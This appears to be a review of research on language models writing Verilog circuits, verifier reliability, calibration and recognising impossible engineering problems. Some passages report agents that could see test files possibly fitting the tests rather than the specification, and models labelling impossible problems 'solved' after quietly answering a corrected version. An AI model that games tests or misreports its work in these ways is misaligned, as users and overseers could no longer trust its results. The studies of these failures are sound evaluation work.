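Liu and colleagues treat solvable failures as slips and unsolvable ones as missing knowledge. Whether a failure is classed as solvable depends on what the same model did in its other nine attempts, not on anything in the code itself. The counter and the shift register, for example, each contain one small mistake.

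The table shows the results for four of the models, as percentages of all attempts. The last column, calculated from the others, shows what share of the designs that reached the test bench passed it.

| Model | Syntactic | Semantic | Solvable | Unsolvable | Passed | Passed, of code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 90.8 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 86.3 | 95 |
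| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 81.7 | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.3 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 64.4 | 91 |

GPT-5.4's and Gemini 3 Pro's errors require different fixes. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's code compiled, but a sixth of it behaved incorrectly. Syntax errors caused 29% of Gemini 3 Pro's attempts to fail, but most of its code that compiled was correct, so giving it the parser's error messages would probably have raised its score a lot.

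More attempts help some models much more than others. Opus 4.6 passed on 90.8% of attempts and solved 93.6% of the problems at least once, a gain of about three points. The gain was eight points for GPT-5.4 and 14 for ScaleRTL-32B, a model specialised in circuit code, which rose from 75.0% to 89.1%. The 4.2% for Opus is lower than the share of problems it never solved (10 of 156, or 6.4%) because its attempts at those problems that failed to compile count as syntactic or semantic failures.

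Together, the 17 models solved 150 problems. The best model solved 148 on its own, so the other 16 added two. Liu and colleagues conclude that combining different models could nearly eliminate functional failures. That is true for a weak model, but replacing it with a better one would achieve almost the same.

### Whether fine-tuning only teaches models to compile

Liu and colleagues also claim that fine-tuning only teaches models to write code that compiles, because functional failures became more common after it. But only code that compiles can fail at the test bench, so a model whose code compiles more often will usually have more functional failures even if its designs are no worse. A fairer measure is the share of compiling code that passes the test bench. The table gives this share for two base models, their fine-tuned versions, and the researchers' own model, which they trained with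 rewards for passing test benches.

| Model | Compiled | Passed | Passed, of code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 36.0% | 11.9% | 33% |
| CodeV-R1-Distill-7B, fine-tuned from it | 94.8% | 66.3% | 70% |
| DS-R1-Distill-32B | 64.3% | 49.0% | 76% |
| ScaleRTL-32B, fine-tuned from it | 97.0% | 75.0% | 77% |
| K2-Think, before reward training | 81.1% | 67.1% | 83% |
| K2-Think, after reward training | 89.8% | 73.1% | 81% |

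The claim fits the 32B pair and K2-Think, where the rate barely changed, but not the 7B pair, where it more than doubled. If fine-tuning had fixed only the grammar and the newly compiling designs had been as good as the old ones, the 7B model would have passed on about 31% of attempts instead of 66%.

The claim could still hold if the base model made its syntax errors mostly on problems it otherwise understood, so that correcting the syntax alone revealed many good designs. The fine-tuned version mainly passed 67 of the 97 problems on which the base model mainly made syntax errors. Someone could test this explanation by correcting only the syntax in the base model's old answers and running them through the test bench.

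Liu and colleagues go further and say that pretraining knowledge sets the limit. Their evidence is that reward training didn't help most on the problems it gave the most practice with. About a quarter of K2-Think's training problems concerned state machines, circuits that move between a fixed set of conditions, yet it solved only about 58% of such problems after training. It had far less practice at connecting wires and solved about 91% of the wiring problems. State machines are harder, though, and the researchers didn't measure how much of either kind of problem the pretraining data contained.

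### What "unsolvable" means after ten attempts

If each attempt at a problem has the same probability p of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one right answer in 50 attempts, but only a 40% chance in ten. Such a problem would therefore have a 60% chance of appearing unsolvable in NVIDIA's test. Even a model with a 26% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that more attempts could move some problems into the solvable class, but they also write that no number of attempts would help with the unsolvable ones.

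Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from n attempts of which c were right. The usual formula gives the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, include a right one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one right answer in ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − C(9, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 126/252, or 50%.

Both formulas apply to one problem at a time, and putting a benchmark average into the first gives results that are too optimistic. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. Llama-3-8B's average success rate per attempt was 27%, which would mean a 96% chance of success within ten attempts if all problems were equally hard. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Similarly, an average of 5% on circuit problems could mean a 50% chance on one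 problem in ten and none on the rest. Fifty attempts would then solve about 10% of the problems, while the formula would predict 92% from the average.

Repeated sampling also helps only if the attempts differ. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at a low setting, such as the 0.2 that Liu and colleagues used, the model tends to repeat itself. *VerilogMonkey* (Niu, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash gained nothing after five attempts at a temperature of zero. At higher temperatures, it eventually solved more problems, and its success rate on the first attempt changed little.

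Niu and colleagues gave six models from 2024 and early 2025 up to 512 attempts at each problem. On a revised version of VerilogEval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 117 problems on the first attempt and 148 at least once. The best 2026 model in NVIDIA's test solved the same number in ten attempts, though the comparison is rough because the problem descriptions differ. GPT-4o rose from 64% to 87%. Five hundred attempts cost between $0.04 and about $8 per problem, depending on the model and the benchmark. The gains were largest on problems of medium length and small on the longest ones.

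Some errors persisted across nearly all the attempts. On one problem, all of a model's wrong answers were identical, and on another there were only three versions of the code. In the four cases of this kind that Niu and colleagues show, at most two attempts in 512 succeeded. For two other problems, the largest group of similar answers was wrong, so choosing the most common answer would have picked a wrong design even though at least one attempt was correct.

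A problem can also stay unsolved because it is faulty. One of the six problems that all 17 models failed in NVIDIA's tests is to write eight clock-triggered flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. The answer is a single line that beginners learn early, `always @(posedge clk) q <= d;`, so the failures seem more likely to come from a fault in the template or the test than from the models. Another of the six is to repair a broken circuit for choosing between two inputs, but the problem doesn't specify which input each setting should choose, so the reader has to infer that from the broken code.

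Other researchers have found similar defects in circuit benchmarks. Fu and colleagues ran the official solutions to 202 tasks from VerilogEval and RTLLM, and 195 passed both simulation and synthesis. Niu and colleagues describe an RTLLM task that asks for a clock signal without supplying an existing clock to derive it from, and whose official solution is wrong. With 90.8% of attempts passing, a few such problems account for a noticeable share of the failures, so NVIDIA's 4.2% reflects a mix of missing knowledge, chance and faulty problems.

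### When the test bench accepts wrong designs

Suppose a model produces a correct design 5% of the time, and a verifier, such as a test bench, accepts every correct design and 10% of the incorrect ones. Of 1,000 attempts, 50 are correct and 950 are incorrect. The verifier accepts all 50 correct designs and 95 incorrect ones, so only 34% of the accepted designs are correct. More attempts add correct and incorrect designs to the accepted set in the same proportion, so the share stays at 34%.

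In general, if p is the chance that an attempt is right, r the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones, then:

share of accepted answers that are right = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Iyengar proves that this share also limits how often a system can succeed if it submits one accepted answer at random. Its chance of success after k attempts is the share multiplied by the chance that the verifier has accepted at least one answer by then. The table applies this formula to the same example.

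| Attempts | At least one is right | The submitted design is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 27% |
| 20 | 64% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 34% |

A stricter verifier helps more than extra attempts. If it accepted 1% of wrong designs instead of 10%, 84% of the accepted designs would be right. Task difficulty matters just as much. If the model were right half the time, 91% of the designs the original verifier accepted would be right. An engineering team that learned to trust its test bench on familiar circuits could therefore get much worse results when using it on unfamiliar ones. The same arithmetic applies to human reviewers.

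*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) contrasts a proof checker, which never accepts a wrong proof, with unit tests, which sometimes accept wrong code. Iyengar measured how often this happens by comparing the original tests of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, with a more thorough version. The original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models presumably make subtler mistakes. A team that upgrades its model should therefore check its tests again, even if they worked well with the old model.

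Having language models judge the answers doesn't reliably help either, even with more judgements per answer. On one set of mathematics problems, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53% and left the overall results about the same. On a set of science questions, the same change improved the results by up to 4.8 points.

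Test benches for circuits also let many wrong designs through, because they try only some of the possible inputs. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, Mandell and Pan, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 44.2% of generated designs that pass all of RTLLM's test benches fail formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to cover every possible input. *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (Chakravertty, Koshti and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic light controller whose code didn't handle an undefined state. The test bench never put the circuit in such a state, so the design passed simulation but then failed synthesis.

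A verifier can reject good designs too, especially if the same model wrote both the design and the test. In a case from *VHDLSuite* (2026), a generated test bench expected a 64-bit constant with the wrong bits set, and the error lasted through three versions. An agent that relied on such a test would keep rewriting a correct design until it matched the mistake. *VHDLSuite* recommends calculating the expected values with a separate reference program where possible.

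Formal equivalence checking avoids the problem of untested inputs by determining whether any input could make the generated design and a reference design give different outputs. *NotSoTiny* (2025) uses it to remove wrong designs that would pass incomplete test benches, although for circuits with memory the proof covers only a limited number of clock cycles. The method suits benchmarks better than new products because, as Li and colleagues point out, a new design often has no reference to compare it with.

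### Larger designs and feedback from the simulator

VerilogEval's designs average 16 lines, far shorter than most commercial circuits. For *RTL-BenchLS*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected about 10,000 designs of up to nearly 500 lines and graded models by formal equivalence. In one task, a model describes a design in words and then rebuilds it from its own description. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the eight models at this task, succeeded on 62.2% of the VerilogEval designs and 23.1% of a sample of 420 from the new collection.

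Part of the loss comes from how the models describe the designs rather than from ignorance of circuits. When Sonnet 4.5 could describe the design as Python code, its score on the larger designs rose to 52.1%. In one failure, GPT-4o wrote that certain bits of an error-checking circuit were combined but didn't say which ones, so later attempts could have rebuilt the circuit only by luck.

In a second task, models had to fill in a missing block of a design, and the best score was 28.2%. One missing block signalled when an 8-bit sum was too large, and the original formula worked for both addition and subtraction. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 supplied the textbook formula for addition, which is wrong when this circuit subtracts. That formula would have passed a test bench that only added numbers.

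The third task was to fix 108 real bugs from public projects, with the faulty code already pointed out. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed 12%. All eight models were released by around the start of 2026, and they worked without tools, so these scores are probably well below what current agents can do.

Agents have an advantage over independent sampling because each attempt can use feedback from the last. How much this helps depends on the feedback. Chakravertty and colleagues put three small open models (1.1 to 8 billion parameters) in a loop with a parser, a simulator and synthesis software. Compiler messages reliably improved the code's syntax, but the loop did little to improve state machines. In one task, the generated code left a turnstile unlocked after someone pushed through, when it should have locked again. The models kept making similar mistakes even after the feedback included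 where the behaviour first went wrong.

Larger models can also get stuck if they are told only that a test failed. *SeqFeed* (Du, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of DeepSeek and MiniMax M3 as agents on 256 practical designs. Agents given only the simulator's error message often guessed at a cause, changed the code, failed again and guessed at another. The researchers then let the agents look up the value of any signal at any clock tick and trace which parts of the code had produced it.

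In one example, a circuit should add 5 and 10 but outputs 20. The agent looks up the running total just before the last number arrives and finds 10 instead of 5. It traces the total back and sees that the circuit adds a number whenever one is available, not only when it accepts one, and so counts the 5 twice. Changing one condition fixes the circuit. These tools raised the pass rate in all six settings, by at least 8.7 percentage points. However, the agents could see the test files, so some of the passing designs may fit the tests better than the specification.

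Hiding some of the tests is a simple precaution against this. *BOOMerang* (2026), in which agents translate processor designs into simulators and back, reports that hidden tests were important for judging how general the agent's improvements were. The agent did poorly on the hidden tests unless the visible ones covered similar cases. Replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5 also improved the agent's progress, whereas Claude Fable 5 cost more without a significant gain.

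The most complete project of this kind succeeded on a task with an unusually good verifier. In *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026), Claude agents wrote the Verilog for an encryption circuit that runs on real hardware. A person reviewed each candidate, and its output then had to match a reference program's byte for byte. Encryption algorithms have exact public definitions, so even a single wrong bit shows up. By contrast, the register map of a niche motor controller has no such reference outside the manufacturer's files.

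Passing every test is also weak evidence that a design is good. In *HSCO-Bench* (2026), agents designed whole chips with a processor and accelerators, which are circuits that speed up particular calculations. Strong models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 produced working chips but almost always included just one common type of accelerator, leaving much of the available hardware unused. Kimi K2.5 tried more ambitious designs with several accelerators, but they failed when tested on hardware.

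## Whether models recognise questions they should not answer

An engineer may unknowingly ask about something that cannot happen, such as the stresses in a turbine disk at a speed that would already have burst it. A model that answers can mislead the engineer even if its arithmetic is correct, because the results are for a state that cannot exist. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested whether 14 models would reject such questions.

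### Thirty pairs of mechanics problems

The researchers generated 30 pairs of problems, six of each of five kinds. The two versions in each pair differ in a single value or assumption, which makes one solvable and the other physically impossible. The solvable version shows whether a model can do the mechanics at all.

| Problem | What makes one version impossible |
|---|---|
| A steel beam over two spans, whose middle support has settled | A load greater than the one that makes the beam collapse |
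| A beam on ground that pushes up but can't pull down | A gauge reading that contradicts the lifting of one end |
| A curved strip that should snap to the other side when pushed | A curve too shallow to snap |
| A turbine disk in an overspeed test | A speed above the one that bursts the disk |
| A disk shrunk tightly onto a shaft | A claim that the disk stays tight after a test that loosens it |

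Two separate solvers had to agree to within one part in a million on every graded number. OpenSees, a public program for simulating structures, also confirmed the flaws in the first three kinds of problem.

The prompt didn't mention that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with a status, "solved" or "cannot solve". A model counted as rejecting a problem if it chose "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer. The researchers switched off tools where they could and gave no credit for replies that used them.

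### A beam that lifts off the ground

In one pair, a beam 7.8 metres long carries 130 kilonewtons at 3.7 metres from its left end and 510 kilonewtons at 6.2 metres. The heavier load pushes the right side into the ground and lifts the left end.

A rough check confirms this. The loads act together like a single load at (130 × 3.7 + 510 × 6.2)/640 = 5.69 metres, or 2.11 metres from the right end. If the beam were rigid and its left end had lifted, the ground pressure would rise in a straight line from zero at the edge of contact to its maximum at the right end, so the total upward force would act a third of the contact length from that end. Balancing the load would therefore require a contact length of 3 × 2.11 = 6.3 metres, leaving the left 1.5 metres in the air. The full calculation, which allows for bending, gives a lifted length of 2.15 metres, with the left end 3.49 millimetres up.

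A gauge at the left end reads 3.49 millimetres upwards in the valid version and 2.84 millimetres downwards in the impossible version. Four models responded to the impossible version as follows.

| Model | Status | What it did with the gauge reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Cannot solve | Calculated an uplift of about 3.49 mm and pointed out the contradiction |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Solved | Called the reading inconsistent, set it aside and gave the numbers for a lifted beam |
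| Claude Sonnet 5 | Solved | Took the reading as proof that the end stayed down, and gave numbers for full contact |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Solved | Used the reading as the end's displacement and built its answer on it |

The gauge reading and the description can't both be right, and neither Sonnet 5 nor Haiku 4.5 flagged the conflict to the user. On a real site, an engineer might well trust a gauge more than a calculation and conclude that the loads or the ground differ from the description.

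### Solving and rejecting are different skills

The table shows each model's first run. The second column covers 25 separate valid problems of the same five kinds. The fourth column gives the number of impossible problems for which the model stated the flaw, whether or not it rejected the problem.

| Model | Valid problems solved (of 25) | Impossible problems rejected (of 30) | Flaw stated (of 30) | Valid versions rejected (of 30) |
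|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 26 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23 | 27 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 30 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 22 | 24 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
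| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Models that solved more problems generally rejected more impossible ones, but there were large exceptions. GPT-5.5 solved 16 valid problems and rejected 28 impossible ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7. Three of GPT-5.5's nine failures on valid problems were stalled calls, so the two models may be about equally good at solving. Opus 4.8 solved the valid version in 25 of the pairs but rejected the impossible version in only 5 of those, so weak mechanics doesn't explain its low rejection count. GPT-5.5 solved the valid version in 18 pairs and rejected the impossible version in 16 of those.

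A model can reject an impossible problem without finding its flaw. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems and 14 valid ones, each time only because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

The models with perfect scores also didn't repeat them on easier problems. On 20 pairs of standard, single-topic problems, Opus 5.5 rejected 18 of the impossible versions, GPT-6 Astra 16 and GPT-5.6 Sol 13. The seven best solvers missed 43 flaws between them on these pairs, and in 25 cases the reply neither checked nor mentioned the flawed information. None of their 13 misses on the harder set were of this kind, possibly because a long calculation tends to expose the contradiction, while a standard formula can produce a number without involving it. The flaws were also of different types, such as missing data or a structure that is free to move, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

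Models are much better at finding errors when asked to look for them. Given 21 faulty worked solutions to check, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 both detected an error in every one. Opus 4.8 also identified the faulty step in all 21, and Sonnet 5 in 20. Without a warning, however, Sonnet 5 rejected only 5 of the 20 impossible versions of the standard problems, and Opus 4.8 only 6.

The samples are too small to rank the best solvers, since a score of 23 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 75% to 98%. The researchers also chose most of the five kinds of problem because Sonnet 5 had failed trial versions of them, so comparing it with the other models is unfair.

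### Correct answers to a different problem

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together gave 12 replies that failed to reject an impossible problem. All 12 stated the flaw, but 11 then answered a corrected problem and reported the original as "solved". Eight of these 11 were about the beam on the ground, where the models disregarded the gauge reading. In another, Fable 5.1 said that the shrunk disk had come loose and gave its remaining pressure on the shaft as zero.

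The other three replies came from Opus 5 on the two-span beam, where the question was how much bending moment remains after loading the beam very heavily and then unloading it. The beam would collapse before reaching that load. Two replies explicitly gave the moment left after unloading from the point of collapse. The third combined the moments at collapse with the removal of 2.61 times the reference load, which is more than the beam can carry. Its result, 126 kilonewton-metres, doesn't correspond to any possible state of the beam.

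An engineer who reads the whole reply might find a corrected answer more useful than a refusal, but software that reads only the status would pass the numbers on as an ordinary result. Six of the 11 corrections appeared in the reason field of the structured answer, and five appeared only in the surrounding text. The format contributed to this, because the prompt required a reason only when the model chose "cannot solve".

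Two language models, GPT-6 Sol and Sonnet 5.5, judged whether each reply had stated the flaw, and GPT-6 Astra settled their disagreements. All three were also among the models under test, although they couldn't see which model had written a reply. No human expert checked their judgements. The 11 corrections have independent support, because their numbers match those of a possible version of the problem. The descriptions of the older models' mistakes depend more on the AI raters. According to the raters, in 14 problems Sonnet 5 made a check that should have exposed the flaw, but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

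### A different label for the same decision

Yang and Wang then retested four Claude models with the choice of "solved" or "flawed" instead of "solved" or "cannot solve". A model that chose "flawed" also had to pick a type of defect and give a reason. They also reran the tests with the original wording over the same period. The table shows results for the original wording first and the new second.

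| Model | Impossible versions rejected | Valid versions solved | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

"Cannot solve" sounds like an admission about the model, while "flawed" describes the problem. A model that has just worked out a corrected answer may reasonably treat the problem as solvable. That would explain why the results changed for a model like Opus 5, which had stated every flaw in its first run. It doesn't fully explain the change in Opus 4.8, which had left half the flaws unstated but now rejected all 30 impossible problems. The list of defect types probably also led Opus 4.8 to check the data.

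With the new wording, three of the four models solved fewer valid problems. False rejections explain only part of this drop. Sonnet 5.5 didn't reject any valid problems but still solved four fewer, which could be ordinary variation between runs. The new wording brought no overall benefit for that model.

Results can vary widely between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in a new run with the same prompt soon afterwards. Its lead over Opus 4.8, which had been 23 to 7, shrank to 12 to 9. The researchers can't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model it was serving or whether Opus 5 is that inconsistent. Either way, one run of a test like this is a poor basis for choosing a model.

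A warning had mixed effects too. On nine of the pairs, the researchers combined the new label with an instruction to check for missing, contradictory or impossible data. Opus 5's rejections rose from three to nine, and Opus 4.8's from one to nine. GPT-5.5 was already rejecting all nine, but with the warning it also rejected two valid problems, and the number of pairs it got entirely right fell from seven to four.

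### Textbook shortcuts

The five kinds of problem are difficult because each combines effects that textbooks often treat separately, such as elastic bending and permanent deformation. For each kind, the researchers worked out the answers a student would get from common simplifications, and kept only problems where every main simplification leads to an error of more than 10% in at least one number.

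A shortcut can be hard to spot when it gets one result right and another wrong, as happened with the curved strip. Pushing the middle of the strip makes it snap to the other side, like the lid of a jam jar. A common simplification describes the strip's changing shape with a single wave. In one trial problem, this gave the force needed to snap the strip to within 0.3% of the correct value, but the bending moment at the clamps was wrong by 68%. An engineer who checked only the force against a measurement would accept the calculation and could then design clamps that fail.

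Yang and Wang write that the wrong answers of the middle-ranking models are mostly recognisable shortcuts. Their counts support this only for Sonnet 5, where seven of 12 failures match a shortcut, including four single-wave calculations for the strip. Opus 4.8 had one match in six failures, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had one in eight. Yang and Wang used Sonnet 5's failures to pick the problems, so the set may favour problems that bring out its typical errors.

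The study uses well-documented mechanics, so it doesn't test rare knowledge. A model can calculate that a gauge reading is impossible, but it can't calculate that the fictional power supply uses `OUTP:START`. For a question like that, the model needs a good estimate of how likely it is to be right.

### Predicting success before an attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They measured the models' overconfidence and ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

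Suppose two models each solve the first two of four tasks and fail the other two, after making these predictions:

| | Task 1 (solved) | Task 2 (solved) | Task 3 (failed) | Task 4 (failed) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 90% | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Overconfidence is the average prediction minus the actual success rate. It is 35 points for model A and zero for model B. The other measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. Model A scores a perfect 1, and model B scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

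If a solved task earns a dollar and a failed one costs a dollar, a task is worth attempting when the chance of success is above 50%. Model A would attempt all four tasks and earn nothing. Subtracting 35 points from its predictions gives 60%, 55%, 45% and 40%, so it would attempt only the first two and earn two dollars. Model B's predictions don't distinguish the tasks, so no such correction can help it.

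Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do and which they could not. Newer and larger Claude models improved on both measures. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

The researchers also offered each model nine contracts in a row, with the same one-dollar stakes. Each model learned the result of every contract it accepted, and could solve about half the tasks. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and earned about nothing on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to decline more contracts, and by the fifth it was accepting about half, so its profits rose. Greater caution let it use its existing ability to tell the tasks apart, which had not improved. The models' decisions were roughly sensible given their own predictions, so the poor results came mainly from the predictions.

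Working on a task didn't reliably improve the predictions. In a third experiment, agents worked on 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on problems they went on to fail. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than those without.

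The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first two experiments had to switch reasoning off, because a model could otherwise solve the task in its hidden reasoning before making a prediction. All the tasks involved Python, which has excellent training coverage, so a 35-point correction that works there could easily be too small for a proprietary controller language.

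### BAS: a score for stated confidence

Deducting points for errors discourages guessing, but any single deduction suits only one level of risk. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, avoid choosing one by averaging over all of them. Their Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) uses the same penalty as threshold scoring, t/(1 − t) for an error at confidence threshold t, and assumes that a model answers whenever its stated confidence s is at least t. Averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, the score for one question is:

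correct answer: s

wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

The logarithm makes confident errors very expensive.

| Stated confidence | Score if correct | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 |

A model gets the best average score by reporting its true chance of being right. A model that is right half the time averages about 0.15 if it reports 50% confidence and about −1.3 if it reports 99%.

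Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-3, on three sets of questions. All 12 scored above zero on multiple-choice medical questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, all 12 scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by assigning zero confidence to every answer. DeepSeek-R1 had the best SimpleQA score, at −0.48. Accuracy was a poor guide to the score. Llama 3.3 answered more questions correctly than gpt-oss-120b (19.4% against 12.0%) but scored lower (−2.97 against −0.66), because it assigned near-total confidence to many of its wrong answers.

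Asking for three possible answers with a probability for each, and keeping the most probable, raised Llama's score from −2.97 to −0.25. Another method uses questions with known answers to measure how much a model overstates its confidence, then corrects the model's later confidence statements. This raised Llama's score to about 0.02.

That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that is right 19.4% of the time and assigns 19.4% confidence to every answer also scores about 0.02. The correction removed Llama's overconfidence, but the corrected confidence scores were barely more useful than a constant. As with model B in the example, they hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so an engineer asking about a particular fact would learn little from them beyond Llama's average accuracy.

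The correction also relies on test questions that resemble those the model will be asked in use. None of the three sets covers engineering equipment, and a correction based on popular products would probably leave a model overconfident about obscure ones.

### Omniscience: points for right answers, deductions for wrong ones

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simpler score that is now regularly used for new models. It came from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including engineering and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero, so it corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong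 answer than a right one to a difficult question.

The current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, v1.1, dates from October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Most models score lower on this version than on the old one because it leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, so when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that rate was 11%. This rate and its score imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and left the rest unanswered or incomplete.

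The comparison depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If each error carried a three-point penalty, as it would at a threshold of 75%, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2 on the same answers. (Models told about the higher penalty might answer differently.) An engineer who checks every command in the manual may prefer Fable 5.1, which gets more answers right, but someone who can't check would be safer with Carbon.

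A very low rate of wrong answers isn't enough either. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, giving a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right. Since its score was no higher than Fable 5.1's 46, it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

Such scores may begin to influence what developers release. According to Raschka, the latest version of Artificial Analysis's overall index weights Omniscience accuracy at 10% and the avoidance of wrong answers at 5%. The 5% weight is small, but it gives developers a reason to train models to abstain.

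The test is less informative about specialised equipment. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports that a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. Such published sources are more likely to be in the training data than a manual behind a customer login. Artificial Analysis also compares models by subject and by programming language, and the differences can be large. On the older questions, Aigazine reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 56 for Python, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 34 and GPT-5.2 with 29. For JavaScript, Gemini 3 Pro led with 56 and Opus 4.5 had 50. Gemini's score differed by 22 points between two of the most widely used languages, so an overall score is a weak guide to how a model will do on a niche language.

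## Comparisons with practising engineers

Published assessments of how well language models do engineers' work range from "near-expert" to about half marks. Much of the variation comes from who wrote the tasks, who graded the answers and whether any engineers did the same work.

*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) tests models on general engineering questions. The other studies use whole jobs. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) draws its jobs from completed building projects, and *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws them from a completed software project at Oracle. *PLE*, short for Physical-Engineering's Last Exam (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), uses design tasks commissioned from practising engineers. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in professional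 engineering software. In *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026), two aerospace engineers used an agent. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, including mechanical and industrial engineers.

| Study | Who wrote the tasks | Who graded the work | Whether engineers did the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERI | GPT-5 Mini | Three language models | No |
| Buildrix | Practitioners, after questions from a language model | Scripts that a language model wrote | Yes, one per task |
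| Oracle project | Researchers, from the project's records | Programs, and a language model for the requirements | Yes, one engineer over four months |
| PLE | Practising engineers, with AI agents for about half the tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 and programs | No score reported |
| EngiWorld | Domain experts with AI help | Programs | No score reported |
| DUCTILE | Researchers, from a company's practice | A program and a language model, with an expert's check | Two engineers, both using the agent |
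| GDPval | Industry experts | Experts who don't know whose work is whose | Yes |

### When models write, answer and grade

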